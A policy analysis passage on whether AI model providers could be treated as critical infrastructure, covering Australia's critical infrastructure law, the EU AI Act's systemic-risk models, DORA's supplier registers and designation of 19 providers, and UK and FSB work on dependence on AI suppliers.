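Australia has gone furthest towards making computing a sector. In 2021 it amended its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act to cover 11 sectors, including "data storage or processing". To count as critical, an asset in that sector must mainly provide commercial storage or processing to government bodies, or to operators of other critical infrastructure whose "business critical data" it handles. That term includes large collections of personal records and the information needed to run the infrastructure.

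A cloud company may not know what its customers store, so the Act requires an infrastructure operator to tell its supplier when the supplier is handling such data. For example, a power company that moves its network plans to a rented server has to inform the server's owner. The supplier then knows that the operator depends on it, but the government does not automatically receive this information.

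Owners of critical data assets must maintain a risk management programme and tell the government who owns and operates the assets. They must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly disrupts essential services, and within 72 hours if it is less serious. The minister can also declare an asset a "system of national significance" after considering how far other critical assets depend on it. These declarations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any involve AI.

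A hosted model processes data, so it might fit the Australian definition if its operator built the service for government agencies or power companies. A chatbot used mainly by the public probably would not, even if a few engineers at a power company relied on it.

### A European list of AI models

The EU's AI Act singles out some AI models for their capabilities and reach, but it does not make them critical infrastructure. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can add other models, and one factor it considers is whether the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

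Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have legal duties in Europe that the infrastructure designations do not impose on them. But the count of business users does not measure dependence, because it gives a hairdresser the same weight as a hospital.

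### From bank contracts to a list of 19 companies

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, comes closest to measuring dependence on shared suppliers. Its supervisors build the list of critical companies from the contracts of the firms that use them:

1. Each financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for technology services. For each one it records the supplier and the function that the service supports, such as payments. For critical or important functions, it also records how hard the supplier would be to replace and which subcontractors the service relies on.
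2. National authorities collect the registers, and the three European financial supervisors combine them.
3. The supervisors assess how critical each supplier is, and give those they intend to designate a chance to object.
4. They publish the list, which they have to update every year.

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) confirms that the registers were the starting point for the first list. The assessment uses four criteria:

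- *Systemic impact* depends on how many financial firms use the supplier and how large their assets are.
- *Importance of the customers* gives more weight to suppliers of the biggest and most interconnected banks.
- *Reliance for critical functions* counts services that ultimately come from the same company, including those that reach the bank through a subcontractor.
- *Substitutability* covers both whether a real alternative exists and how difficult it would be to move data and work to it.

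On November 18, 2025, the supervisors named 19 companies, which TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes as a mix of cloud companies, data centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology specialists. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them, although DORA would allow their designation. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company providing services such as software or data analytics counts as a technology supplier under DORA. A developer's absence from the list is some evidence that few banks were using its models directly for critical functions in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about late 2026.

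Supervisors can demand documents from a designated company, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If it refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day. Supervisors cannot force the company to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort national authorities can order banks to suspend their use of the service.

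British and European supervisors agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical third-party technology providers, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg are on both the British and European lists of these providers.

### Extending the registers to AI

If power companies, hospitals and water utilities kept similar registers, an analyst could combine them and count the sectors in which one developer's model supports an essential function. This count would measure breadth much better than surveys of AI use do. The registers also contain evidence about substitutability and about speed, since firms state how quickly they need to restore each function.

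They would not supply the coefficients for an inoperability model. A bank might report that a hosted model supports payments and would be hard to replace, without saying whether losing it would stop 5% of payments or 90%. Supervisors could collect that information by adding the question about lost output suggested earlier for the US sector assessments.

AI inside other products would be a much harder problem. Suppose six of a country's 100 banks, with 20% of the banks' total assets, use a developer's model directly for critical functions. Another 20 smaller banks, with 10% of the assets, buy a software company's payment-screening tool, which uses the same model.

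| What the supervisors count | Share of banks | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contracts only | 6% | 20% |
| Direct contracts and the screening tool | 26% | 30% |

If supervisors looked for suppliers with at least 10% on both measures, the developer would qualify only if they counted the tool. DORA allows for this by requiring information about subcontractors. But the 20 banks would not have to list the developer if they decided that the tool did not support a critical function. They also might not know which model the tool used, or might miss a change of model between annual registers.

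Even a complete register would not necessarily identify the AI a bank uses. DORA's standard categories include cloud software and data analysis but not AI models. A contract with Microsoft for cloud software could cover email, an OpenAI model or both. The registers also do not record model versions, and they leave out free downloaded models and unapproved chatbots because the bank has no contract for them.

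Filling in the registers is difficult even without these additions. In a 2024 trial, only 6.5% of the registers financial firms submitted passed all 116 data quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. A small water utility would have more trouble than a bank. Regulators could reduce the work by asking operators only about functions that could not continue without AI.

### What financial authorities have said about AI suppliers

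Financial authorities have been asking about AI suppliers for longer than most other regulators. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a third of the AI uses that UK financial firms reported came from outside suppliers, up from 17% two years earlier. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers named, compared with 73% for the top three cloud suppliers. By this measure, model supply was less concentrated than cloud supply, but the survey counted how often suppliers were named, not how much each firm would lose if a supplier failed.

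In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that relying on a few AI suppliers could create systemic risk, particularly if firms could not switch quickly during a disruption. It planned to keep monitoring the problem. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised regulators for waiting to see what happened, and asked for AI-specific stress tests.

In an October 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across the major economies, examined how those authorities monitor AI. It found that most were at an early stage and lacked comparable data. The report used generative AI suppliers as a case study and suggested indicators that authorities could collect to track how much firms rely on them.

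Progress since then has been gradual. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, still considered dependence on outside suppliers a leading priority in November 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). The FSB has made AI one of its priorities for 2027 and plans to publish its work programme early that year. Better figures from these bodies would show how much banks and insurers depend on AI suppliers, but not whether the power companies and telephone networks serving those firms depend on the same suppliers.
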